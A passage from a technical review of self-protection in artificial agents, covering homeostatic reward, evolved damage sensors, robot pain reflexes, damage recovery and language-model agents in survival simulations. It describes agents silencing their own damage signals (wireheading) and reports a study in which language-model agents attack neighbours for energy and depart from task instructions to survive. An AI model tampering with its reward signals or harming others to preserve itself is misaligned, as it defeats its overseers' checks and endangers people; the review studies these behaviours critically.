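Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, in *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, tested four ways of increasing the penalty near a joint limit. They again found that penalties slowed learning, but they used the same arm and learning rule as before. In a different reaching task, however, Tamosiunaite and colleagues found that a penalty at the joint limits made learning faster. Their agent also earned reward for getting closer to the target, so it had more guidance than a single reward at the end would provide.

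### Reward for restoring the body

With a penalty or an input, the designer still has to decide what the agent should want. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011 and developed in 2014, derives the reward from the state of the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory. The body has $N$ internal quantities $h_i$, such as energy and temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The drive measures how far the body is from all of them:

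$$d(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^m\right)^{1/n}$$

The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose energy has a set point of 10 and is currently at 4. With $m = n = 1$, the drive is the distance from the set point, 6. A meal of 3 raises energy to 7 and lowers the drive to 3, so the reward is 3. The same meal at an energy level of 10 would overfeed the agent and give a reward of −3.

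When $m > n > 1$, the drive grows faster the further the body is from its set points. The table compares the linear drive with a curved one in which $m = 3$ and $n = 2$.

| Event | Reward, linear drive | Reward, curved drive |
|---|---|---|
| Meal of 3 at energy 4 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Meal of 3 at energy 7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Meal of 3 at energy 10 | −3 | −5.2 |
| Meal of 3 at energy 4, with temperature also 6 from its set point | 3 | 5.2 |
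| Even chance of a meal of 6 or nothing, at energy 4 | 3 | 7.3 |

With the curved drive, food brings more reward to an agent when it is hungry, but less if it is also freezing. The agent prefers a guaranteed meal of 3 units to a gamble with the same average, so it avoids risk without any of the criteria described earlier, such as CVaR. It also weighs losses more heavily than gains. At energy 7, losing 3 units brings a penalty of 9.5, while gaining 3 brings a reward of only 5.2.

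Maximising this reward turns out to be the same as keeping the body close to its set points over time. For a path that ends at the set points, nearly all the terms in the discounted sum of rewards cancel, leaving

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive $d(H_0)$ is the same for every path, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least total discounted drive. This works only if $\gamma$ is below 1. Without discounting, every path back to the set points would give the same total reward, however much harm the agent suffered on the way.

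The formula also shows how a set point differs from a penalty. Suppose an injury raises the drive by 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A penalty would subtract 5 whatever happened next. With a set point, the agent loses 5 when it is injured but gains 5 when the injury heals. If the injury heals one step later, the net loss is $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$. If it heals ten steps later, the net loss is about 3.3, and if it never heals, the loss is the full 5. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid lasting damage more than brief damage, and to let injuries heal.

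A simulated agent can also learn to prepare for harm. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, which Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell came before a fall in body temperature. The agent learned to shiver at the bell, which warmed it in advance and offset the fall. Suppose shivering warms the body by 1 degree and the cold then cools it by 2. With the curved drive, the discounted deviation is 1.9 if the agent shivers early and 2.5 if it waits, so shivering early is better. With the linear drive, the values are 1.9 and 1.8, so waiting is better. Whether an agent learns to prepare therefore depends on the shape of its drive as well as its ability to learn.

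The designer or evolution still has to determine the drive's shape and set points. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the drive should follow the odds of survival. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but an engineer would first have to know those odds.

### Behaviour that keeps a body going

Drive reduction can produce quite complex behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which agents learned to move their whole bodies because they needed food to return to their set points. Other agents have learned from camera images. Dulberg and colleagues divided the work among several learners, each responsible for one need and competing to choose the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report that this made the agents more efficient in complex environments.

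Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built worlds in which an agent's body runs down. In one, the agent fetches food along a row of five squares. Its energy has a set point of 0 and falls by 0.003 at every step, while each meal adds 0.1. The run ends if energy goes below −1 or above 1. An agent that starts at 0 and does nothing reaches the lower limit after about 333 steps. To keep its energy steady, it has to eat about once every 33 steps.

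In a second world, an agent can move freely across a field until its energy falls below −0.7, when it can no longer move. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable when its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, so a well-fed agent has 700 steps in which it can still find food, then 300 in which only a partner can save it. To feed itself, the agent therefore has to act well before the danger is greatest.

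*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that vulnerability should make agents better at coping with new situations. According to the paper, an agent that can lose its sensors, its limbs or its life has to keep many future options open, and doing so for long requires learning what causes what. This knowledge should still be useful after the world has changed, unlike a habit that suits one task. The argument is plausible, but the paper outlines a way of studying it and does not report an experiment. Vulnerability could also make adaptation harder, because an agent that loses the use of its sensors while learning has less to learn from. A fair test would train two agents with the same learning rule, let damage impair only one of them, and change the task for both.

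### Damage sensors that evolve

An agent can only learn from damage that its sensors detect. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, a February 2026 preprint, Maass, Janzen and colleagues used evolution to design the sensors. The preprint simulates a bricklayer's knee and came out seven months before the single-life model of floor layers, which also simulates a knee.

The agent cannot observe how damaged the knee is. Instead, 64 sensors receive measures of mechanical load, such as stress and strain. Each sensor combines them with its own weights and responds when the result passes a threshold. Its activity $a_i$ builds up under a lasting load and fades afterwards:

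$$a_i(t) = (1-\beta_i)\,a_i(t-1) + \beta_i\,\sigma\big(\alpha_i(w_i^\top x_t - \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of measures, $w_i$ the sensor's weights, $\theta_i$ its threshold and $\alpha_i$ its sensitivity. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_i$ sets how quickly the sensor reacts. A weighted average of all the sensors' outputs gives one damage signal between 0 and 1.

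Learning takes place on two levels. Within a simulated life, the sensors stay fixed and the agent learns how hard to work. Its policy takes the damage signal as an input, and both the signal and actual damage reduce its reward. Between lives, an evolutionary algorithm changes the sensors. It scores each design by how well an agent performs after learning with it, minus the actual damage to the knee. The algorithm tested 320 designs and trained an agent for at least 100,000 steps with each, so the sensors come from at least 32 million steps of experience across all the agents.

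Maass and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. The full system averaged 0.166 on the task, compared with 0.012 for an agent with hand-designed sensors. An agent penalised for actual damage but given no damage signal did worst, at −0.024. This is some evidence that a signal warning of damage works better than a penalty for damage alone. Because the signal was both an input and a penalty, it is unclear from this experiment which of the two helped.

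Another part of the system predicts how a healthy knee would respond to the work and raises the signal when the agent's knee responds differently. Without this part, damage in a long test was 4.01, compared with −0.045 for the full system. The difference is large, but the negative figure is odd because Maass and colleagues define damage as never below zero. They also say that a memory of past injuries improves the system, yet an agent without that memory scored 0.488 at age 60, well above the full system's average. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that the memory's effects were mixed.

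In the abstract, high-risk actions fall by 23% with age, but in the conclusion the 23% fall is in preferred work intensity. In the detailed results, average intensity falls by 18%, from 0.642 at age 20 to 0.528 at age 80. The share of gentle work rises from 12.9% to 25.7%.

These figures come from a separate group of five agents trained at each age, so no agent became more careful as its own knee wore out. The trend may also have been a stage in learning, because it disappeared with more training. After 500,000 steps instead of 50,000, the agents settled on an action of about 0.99 at every age. Maass and colleagues describe this value as protective, although in the main experiment a high value means hard work.

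### An inferred signal in a world without damage

In *Exploration Through Introspection* (January 2026), Petrowski and Gašić use an agent without damage sensors. It infers from its own rewards whether it is in a hidden state that they call "pain". The agent lives on a seven-by-seven grid with food in one corner and nothing that can hurt it.

After each step the agent calculates its "happiness", a weighted sum of up to three parts: the food reward, how the outcome compares with its expectations, and how it compares with a fixed level of aspiration. A value below zero counts as a noxious observation. A hidden Markov model, which estimates a state that cannot be observed directly, uses these observations to calculate the probability that the agent is in "pain". This probability is called the "pain-belief". The agent subtracts a multiple of it from its happiness and learns from the result by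 Q-learning.

In the normal version of the model, one noxious observation raises the belief from 22% to about 70%, and a harmless one right afterwards lowers it to about 8%. In the version meant to resemble chronic pain, noxious observations are equally likely in both states, so they carry no information. The belief stays at about 78% whatever happens, and the agent loses a fixed amount at every step.

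The table gives the average number of steps the agent spent on the food in a life of 5,000 steps. The food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Each figure is the best result from a search over many settings, averaged over 300 runs.

| What happiness includes | No belief | Normal belief | Chronic belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
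| Comparison with an aspiration | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |

A small constant loss at every step could explain the gains more simply than Petrowski and Gašić's account, which credits the agent's model of its own internal state. In the first row, happiness can never be negative, so the agent with the normal belief never makes a noxious observation. Its belief settles at about 5%, and it also loses a small fixed amount at every step. This loss was enough to double its score. If untried actions start with a value of zero, a constant loss makes the agent value familiar actions less than untried ones, so it leaves a corner soon after the food has gone. Comparing each outcome with a fixed aspiration also subtracts a constant, which would explain why the belief adds almost nothing in the last row.

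The model therefore supports the idea that a constant penalty encourages exploration, but it does not test whether an inferred damage signal protects a body. In a world with real hazards, the same exploration could be dangerous.

### Silencing the signal

A learner improves its reward, which may depend on a sensor rather than the body itself. Suppose the gripper earns 2 for each part it fetches from beside the hot plate, and half its trips end in a burn that subtracts 10. The average trip earns −3, so the gripper stays away. Now suppose it can slide a cover over its heat sensor for a penalty of 1, applied once. Ten trips then earn a total of 19, and the pads burn about five times without any penalty. A set point has the same weakness if the program calculates the drive from the sensor. The problem cannot arise in Yoshida and Man's worlds, because the program gives each agent its true energy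 level.

If an agent senses damage through an input that doesn't affect its reward, it gains nothing by disabling that input. It also has no reason to avoid damage, unless the damage interferes with something it is rewarded for.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026), an October preprint, simulates a body in which learning can change the effect of a damage signal. The preprint also proposes a theory of why experiences feel good or bad, but the simulation can be judged without it. The body has tissue in several places and a store of energy. Activity brings in food but strains injured tissue, and repairs use energy. When receptors detect damage, their signal changes activity by one learned amount at the injured place and by another in the whole body.

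When Balduzzi trained these amounts to preserve energy and tissue, the body learned to spare the injured part and to rest. It rested more when repairs took more energy, and it lost less tissue than before training. When he then trained them on a measure of the body's overall responsiveness, which the receptors' signal could raise, the body learned to become more active when injured. Its score rose at first, but then it ran out of energy and lost the tissue. Balduzzi calls this a wirehead, a system that increases its own reward signal while sacrificing what the signal is meant to represent.

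Muting a damage signal can sometimes help. In a further experiment, Balduzzi let hunger influence the response to injury. In all ten simulated bodies, training made a hungry body rest less when injured. It lost more tissue but kept finding food, which makes sense if starvation is the more urgent danger. A false signal can also cause harm. When Balduzzi set the energy signal to half its true level, the body became less active, found less food, and its actual energy level fell. His model is very simple and he claims only qualitative results, but they suggest that the outcome depends on what the training measures.

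Maass and colleagues' system has some protection of this kind. Their agents cannot change their sensors during life, and evolution scores each design by actual damage, so an insensitive sensor does not improve a design's score just by giving a low signal. One of their measures of success is less reliable. They call the evolved sensors 2.8 times as efficient as the hand-designed ones because the average signal fell from 0.49 to 0.18. A lower signal could mean a safer knee or a less sensitive sensor, and only the damage figures can distinguish the two. Scoring by actual damage also requires someone to measure it, which a designer can do in a simulation but an agent on its own cannot.

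### Stopping altogether

An agent that receives penalties for harm and no rewards does best by keeping still. The NAO arm had a reason to move because it received a reward of 10 for reaching the target. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the agent has to act because it starves if it stays idle. Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument on the same condition, that an inactive agent drifts towards a state from which it cannot recover.

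Drive reduction still leaves a gap, because the proof given earlier covers only paths that end at the set points and so leaves out death. If an agent dies after $k$ steps and the program counts nothing afterwards, its total reward is

$$d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t d(H_{t+1}) - \gamma^k d(H_k)$$

The last term is the drive at the moment of death, which the agent can no longer reduce. Starvation therefore brings a large penalty, but a sudden death in good condition brings none and can even give the agent a higher total than surviving would. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent that starts at its set points and lives on with a drive of about 1 can expect a total of −1, while one that dies at once gets 0.

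Another of Yoshida and Man's experiments has a similar gap. One agent could either eat food or pass it to a partner who had no other source, and the run ended for both if either went ten steps without energy. The first agent's drive initially depended only on its own energy. It rarely passed any food, and training did not make the runs longer, even when it could observe the partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man explain that passing food always puts the agent's own energy at risk, while eating never does. The agent's drive also did not count the end of the run as a deviation. When they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, it began to share and the runs became long.

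A designer could close the gap by counting death as a large deviation from the set points, but that would bring back a penalty for a single event, and the designer would again have to choose its size.

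## Robots that withdraw, anticipate and work around damage

A simulation can give an agent its exact energy level or the true condition of a knee, but a physical robot has only its sensors, and its motors need time to move a heavy arm. Engineers who wanted physical robots to protect themselves have mostly started with reflexes.

### Graded withdrawal

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, built a reflex for a seven-jointed KUKA arm with a BioTac sensor, an artificial fingertip that measures pressure, vibration and temperature. The controller makes each joint behave like a spring that pulls towards a target angle. Leaving out the terms for damping and gravity, the torque on a joint is

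$$\tau = K\,(q_d - q) + \tau_{ff}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_d$ is the target angle, $K$ is the stiffness of the spring and $\tau_{ff}$ is an extra push. More pressure moves the target further from the object, repeated contacts stiffen the spring, and a deep or fast impact increases the push. Once the contact ends, all three gradually return to normal.

The size of these changes depends on which of four classes the contact falls into.

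| Kuehn and Haddadin's class | Contact | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | None or soft | Hold the position and push back |
| Light pain | Light | Retract smoothly, then return |
| Moderate pain | Strong | Retract quickly and further, then return more slowly |
| Severe pain | Hard | Abandon the task and go limp, with the motors only holding up the arm's weight |

Kuehn and Haddadin simulated the effects of depth and speed, and tested pressure, repetition and heat on the real arm. When a person pressed the fingertip with increasing force, the arm produced the reaction for each class. When it touched a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, it moved every joint by 5 degrees, waited four seconds and went back. If the cup were still there, the arm would touch it again, because the controller does not record where the cup was. A severe contact leaves the arm limp until a person intervenes, which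 is a sensible precaution in a laboratory but would leave a robot working alone stranded.

An older design, described by Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, adds a short memory of collisions. After a collision, the robot moves away and avoids the coordinates of the impact until a simulated pain signal dies out. A model of masses, springs and dampers generates the signal, so a harder impact keeps the robot away for longer. How long the obstacle remains there does not affect how long the robot stays away.

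Other engineers have programmed robots to react before an impact. Shimizu and colleagues gave the humanoid robot iCub a set of whole-body movements that protect its head and torso in a fall, along with local reactions to particular conditions during the fall. They optimised the system for falls that begin from a still, upright pose. The system for soccer robots mentioned earlier can handle a fall from any position, but only on an even floor. Neither system relies on learning, and both work best in the conditions their designers planned for.

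### Skins that trigger the withdrawal

A robot usually sends its touch readings to a central computer, which takes time and bandwidth. Electronic skins can do some of the processing in the skin itself. In the University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, a circuit built into the skin converts pressure into voltage spikes whose frequency depends on the force. The researchers set a threshold at which a robot hand recoiled from a sharp jab in the palm. The heat-sensing arm in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* also uses a threshold, and a motor runs a fixed movement when the voltage exceeds it.

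Researchers in Hong Kong presented a more elaborate skin in December 2025. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), intense or lasting pressure triggers a protective response without central processing. TechSpot describes a test in which a robotic arm wearing the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. Each sensor also sends a regular pulse to confirm that it is working. If the pulses stop, the network marks that patch as damaged or disconnected, and someone can replace it because the skin is modular.

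Some skins also change with use. The sensor in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* contains a transistor that keeps a trace of earlier stimulation, which alters its later output. It could support a reflex whose strength changes.

Speed is the main argument for local reflexes, but the published figures are hard to compare.

| System | What its developers or reporters give | What the figure measures |
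|---|---|---|
| Kuehn and Haddadin's arm | No reaction time | – |
| Hong Kong skin | "Within milliseconds" | The system's response, with no exact figure |
| Skin with over 10,000 sensors | 10.6 milliseconds | How finely the skin resolves touch in time |
| EPFL gripper | About twice as fast as the software route | Release of a hot block |

The Hong Kong figure comes from New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?*, which also reports that the skin covers only limited areas so far. The 10.6 milliseconds come from the preprint *Large-scale iontronic skins with neural-hierarchical processing architecture*, in which robots used the skin to avoid injury. The time from first contact until the arm is clear determines the damage, and none of these figures measures it. Electronics could easily be faster than the human withdrawal reflex, but the robot still has to stop and reverse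 a moving arm.

### What a better reflex adds

Most of these systems depend on a fixed threshold, whereas people withdraw more strongly from greater heat. Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and colleagues (2025), in *A Bio-mimetic Neuromorphic Model for Heat-evoked Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex in Upper Limb*, modelled this with a small network of artificial neurons that communicate in spikes. They trained it to match measurements of the human forearm, in which reflex strength grows exponentially with temperature $T$. Relative to its strength at 52 °C, the target is

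$$\rho = 1.268^{\,T-52}$$

The reflex should therefore double in strength about every 3 °C. It is 15% as strong at 44 °C as at 52 °C, and 62% as strong at 50 °C.

Wang and colleagues heated a robot skin cell with a one-kilowatt lamp and fed the recording to their network and to copies of three earlier designs. The earlier designs only switched on at fixed temperatures of 35.7, 43.7 and 46.8 °C. The new network varied its response with the heat. It also responded to several brief warmings, each too weak to trigger it alone, as the human reflex does.

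The comparison is useful, but it measures how closely the reflex resembles a person's. Wang and colleagues did not connect the reflex to a moving arm, so it is unclear whether a graded response would prevent more damage than a well-chosen threshold. During training, the network learns how strongly to react to heat, but not how to tell from a distance that something is hot.

The other contact reflexes have the same limit, however fast or finely graded they are. They also respond the same way whatever the robot is doing. If an arm is carrying a hot pan over someone's lap, letting go could burn that person. Asked whether robots need to feel pain as people do, Haddadin told the Technical University of Munich (2021) that artificial pain is "nothing more than a technical signal". The same signal could also be used for learning.

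### When the reflex is the teacher

In the early 1990s, Paul Verschure and colleagues developed distributed adaptive control, an architecture in which a collision reflex trains a robot to respond to what it senses at a distance. The robot starts with a built-in reflex to back off and turn away when a collision sensor fires. Its distance sensors also register the obstacle, but at first their signals don't affect the motors. During a collision, the distance sensors and the units that drive the reflex are active together, and a Hebbian rule strengthens the connections between units that are active at the same time. After some collisions, the distance signal alone can trigger the turn.

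Once the distance signal can activate the reflex units by itself, the two are active together even when nothing has hit the robot. Under a plain Hebbian rule, the connection between them therefore keeps growing. This growth has to be limited, for example by letting the connections gradually decay.

Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter found a neater solution. In the version of their learning rule from 2006, called input correlation learning, the weight $\omega$ of an early cue changes according to

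$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = \mu\,u_1\,\frac{du_0}{dt}$$

Here $u_1$ is the early cue, $u_0$ is the reflex signal and $\mu$ is the learning rate. The motors receive the sum $u_0 + \omega u_1$. The weight $\omega$ can change only while the reflex signal is changing, so learning stops by itself if the robot avoids every collision. An earlier version of the rule used the rate of change of the motor output instead. That output includes the cue's own contribution, so the weight could drift without any collision.

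Suppose a small wheeled robot drives towards a wall. Its distance signal rises steadily from 0 at 30 centimetres to 1 at the wall. Its bumper signal is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the robot turns away as soon as the motor signal reaches 0.5.

On the first approach, the weight $\omega$ is 0 and the robot hits the wall. The bumper signal jumps from 0 to 1 while the distance signal is 1, which adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the weight. The reflex then turns the robot away. By the time the bumper comes free, the distance signal has dropped to 0.4, so the bumper signal's drop back to 0 subtracts $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, leaving the weight at 0.3.

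| Approach | Weight before | What happens | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Hits the wall | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Motor signal reaches only 0.3, so hits the wall again | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Turns 5 cm from the wall | 0.6 |
| 4, at higher speed | 0.6 | Starts to turn at 5 cm, but too late | 0.9 |
| 5, at higher speed | 0.9 | Turns 13 cm from the wall | 0.9 |

Each collision increases the weight overall because the distance signal is stronger at the start of the contact than at the end. If it were equally strong at both points, the two changes in the weight would cancel out and the robot would learn nothing. The published rule also filters the signals so that they last longer, which lets the robot connect a cue with a collision that follows a little later. The reflex remains useful after learning, as the fourth approach shows. When the robot drives faster, its old margin is too small,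 and the new collision corrects the weight without anyone having to change a setting.

This scheme uses no reward and stores no value. The designer supplies the reflex and chooses which sensors could give early warning, but doesn't have to assign a number to harm, as someone did for the gripper's Q-learning by setting a burn at −10. The scheme also avoids some of the problems of training an agent on its own mistakes, because each mistake ends in a withdrawal.

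However, the robot only learns to make the reflex's turn earlier. If a second wall blocked that turn, the rule would not find another way out, so by the earlier tests the response looks more Pavlovian than instrumental. The response also does not fade. If someone replaces the wall with a curtain that the robot could safely push through, the robot still turns away, so the bumper is never pressed and the weight stays at 0.9. The robot also has to collide at least once before it learns to turn early. Porr and Wörgötter's early demonstrations used a robot with bumpers and range finders, for which hitting a wall does little harm.

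Larger networks can learn the same kind of anticipation from richer signals. In *Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Richardson (2018) contrasts Kuehn and Haddadin's reflex-only approach with work by Sur and Ben Amor in which a robot learns to anticipate disturbances. Richardson's own system predicts collisions by combining vision with the robot's sense of its joints, and derives its reward from such signals instead of an expert-designed penalty. Richardson tested it in a simulated game of dodge ball.

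### The arm that learns what is hot

*Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, by Junge, Qiu and Hughes at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, describes a setup close to the gripper and warning lamp from the first section. A robot arm had to clear blocks from a mock stove. A red light beside a hotplate meant the plate was on and any block on it was hot. The heat came from battery-powered elements in the blocks, and "hot" meant anything above 30 °C, so the arm was never in danger.

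A heat sensor on one finger of the gripper was connected to both a microcontroller and a simple analogue circuit. When the sensor's voltage crossed a threshold, the circuit cut off the microcontroller's commands and forced the gripper open. The gripper released about twice as fast through the circuit as through the microcontroller. The shorter path explains only part of the difference, because the circuit also briefly drove a 12-volt motor at 30 volts. Junge and colleagues acknowledge that a faster microcontroller could react as quickly, and that the heat sensor itself limits the speed.

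The reflex also labelled the training data. A webcam above the stove photographed each arrangement of plates, lights and blocks, and an image-recognition network estimated the probability $p$ that each block was hot. The arm earned 1 for picking up a cold block, lost 2 for picking up a hot one, and got 0 for leaving a block alone. Its expected reward for picking up a block was therefore

$$-2p + (1-p) = 1 - 3p$$

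so it reached for a block if $p$ was below one third. At first it chose at random. The share of random choices was $e^{-0.3n}$ after $n$ rounds of training, or about 22% after five rounds and 5% after ten.

Whenever the arm had touched at least one hot block, the program marked the hot blocks in the photograph, including a little of their surroundings, and added the photograph to its collection. It made 14 altered copies by rotating, rescaling and flipping the image, and then retrained the network on the whole collection.

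The experiment used 30 arrangements, and the arm judged 14 of the last 15 perfectly. The network's average confidence when it correctly identified a hot block rose from below 50% to over 90%, and after six rounds of training it rarely mistook a cold block for a hot one. Since the blocks looked almost identical, the network must have learned something about the plates and lights.

Junge and colleagues then looked for that knowledge with what they call thought experiments. They pasted a picture of a block into a photograph at 225 different positions and had the network predict each time whether the block would be hot. The predictions formed a heat map of the stove that showed which plate was on, even in three scenes with objects new to the network. The arm could use the map to decide whether to grasp those objects, which is a modest form of model-based control.

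Thirty arrangements is a small sample, and Junge and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the training labels and to how much the arm explored. The red light also meant the same thing throughout, so an engineer who knew its meaning could have programmed the arm to leave blocks beside a red light, and it would have avoided every burn from the start. The experiment shows that a robot can use a reflex to learn a visual warning quickly, but the warning would have had to change to show that the robot needed to learn it.

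### Carrying on with a damaged body

When a robot fails to prevent damage, it has to work with what is left. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred a model of its body's layout from its movements. After losing part of a leg, the robot revised the model and used it to work out a new way of moving.

Cully and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot walked, they simulated an intact copy of it and built a map of different gaits, describing each gait by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground, rated on five levels. Six feet give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and the program stored the fastest gait it found for each of about 13,000 of them. This map is inherited knowledge, much like the initial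 policies and models on Watkins's list.

When the robot is damaged, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot manages 0.10. The program lowers its predictions for that gait and for similar ones, which probably rely on the same broken leg, and barely changes the others. The robot then tries a very different gait, predicted to reach 0.28, and measures 0.26. The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best remaining prediction. If that prediction is 0.27, the threshold is 0.243, so the robot stops searching and keeps the second gait.

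The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including missing legs, in under two minutes each time. A robot arm using the same method coped with 14 kinds of joint failure. A reflex could not do this, and a library of repairs could do it only if the designers had anticipated each kind of damage.

Cully and colleagues' robot had to stop its work to run the trials, but some later robots could adapt as they moved. In *Reset-Free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) let a damaged six-legged robot learn while it walked to a series of targets among obstacles, without anyone returning it to the start. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) trained a small legged robot's model of its own movement so that a little recent experience was enough to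 update it. The robot could then adjust to a missing leg as it ran. The same method handled slopes and heavy loads, which also change the effects of the robot's commands.

These methods restore performance but do not necessarily protect the body. Cully and colleagues' robot looked for the fastest gait that still worked. If that gait put weight on a cracked leg, the search would not penalize it until the leg broke and the robot slowed down. An animal with a sprained ankle limps even when it could run. For a robot to do the same, its search would need a damage signal as well as a measure of speed, and few physical robots seem to have combined the two.

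### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot has to detect an injury before it can spare the injured part. The Hong Kong skin does this through its regular pulses, but they only show whether a sensor has stopped signalling. The last research chapter of Mahajan's thesis, based on work with Tang, Li, Havoutis and Seymour, takes a more general approach. Robots repeat many movements, so a robot can learn what it normally senses during each one and treat a deviation as a sign of a fault.

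Their method, neural associative skill memories, trains a network to predict the sensations that accompany a movement. It needs no labelled examples of faults, because the robot's next readings show whether the prediction was right. The learning rules are local, meaning each connection changes according to signals available there, as synapses in a brain are thought to do.

An invented example shows how the comparison can both detect a fault and locate it. For each sensor $i$, take the difference between the reading $x_i$ and the prediction $\hat{x}_i$, and divide it by the sensor's usual variation $\sigma_i$:

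$$E = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Halfway through a lift, the predicted force on a gripper's finger is 2 newtons, give or take 0.2, and the predicted torque at its elbow is 5 newton-metres, give or take 0.1. The sensors measure 0 and 5.1. When each error is divided by its margin and squared, the finger adds 100 to the total error and the elbow adds 1. A total this large shows that something is wrong, and the finger is the place to look because nearly all of the error comes from there.

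Mahajan demonstrates the idea with two pick-and-place skills. The network detects a fault, isolates it and makes a reactive correction. One network holds several skills and infers from context which one is under way, so nobody has to tell it which expectations to use. This matters for self-protection because the same force on a finger may be normal when the robot is lifting a box but a sign of trouble when it is waving.

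However, the same unexpected sensation can have different causes that call for different reactions. A worn motor and an unusually heavy part, for example, could produce the same error at the elbow. The method is also much less useful for movements the robot has never made than for those it has practised many times. It complements damage recovery quite well, because the robot could use the skill memory to decide when to start looking for a new gait, and perhaps which leg to spare while it looks.

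### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares a reflex-only robot with a learning robot on the same task while the setting changes. Wang and colleagues compared reflexes with one another. Junge and colleagues compared two routes for the same reflex and then watched the learner improve. It would not be hard to run such a test with the mock stove by changing the meaning of the lights halfway through.

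This example uses Junge and colleagues' rewards and assumes that half the blocks are hot. At first, a red light means a block is hot and a green light means it is cold. Later, the colours swap. The table shows the average reward per block for three arms, all with the same heat reflex.

| Arm | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex only, tries every block | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reflex and a fixed rule to avoid red lights | 0.5 | −1 |
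| Reflex and learning | Rises from −0.25 to 0.5 | Falls to −1, then rises to 0.5 if it relearns |

The fixed rule does best until the colours swap and worst afterwards. If the learner needs $n$ blocks to relearn, and the colours swap every $N$ blocks, its total between swaps is about $-n + 0.5(N-n)$. This is more than the reflex-only arm gets if $N$ is greater than $1.5n$, but it is more than the 0 an arm gets by never touching anything only if $N$ is greater than $3n$.

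The EPFL arm might relearn slowly, for much the same reason as Lipton and colleagues' agent with the fear model. The arm keeps all its old photographs of hot blocks beside red lights, and it would avoid the blocks from which it could learn that the danger had gone.

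## Language-model agents in survival simulations

The EPFL arm had to touch hot blocks before it could learn what the red light meant. An agent that runs on a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) can read a warning instead. In survival simulations, a program describes the agent's situation in words at each step, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. Some of these agents avoid dangers that have never hurt them, even without a built-in reflex or a punishment signal.

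### Scarcity and attacks

Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell published in 1996, is a simulated world where agents with simple fixed rules gather sugar to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) replaces the fixed rules with language models. The world is a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt describes these rules, including death, but contains no instruction to survive.

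The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. With plenty of food, the agents foraged well and reproduced, though this part of the study used only GPT-4o-mini. Reproduction is poor evidence of a survival instinct, because offspring use up energy and do nothing to keep the parent alive. The agents may simply have been trying one of the actions available to them.

To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could add at most about 20 more steps. In a second version, they also told the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

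In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and the prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die.

The paper gives percentages but not the number of runs. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six runs per condition, so the table shows the results as counts out of six.

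| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" version | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
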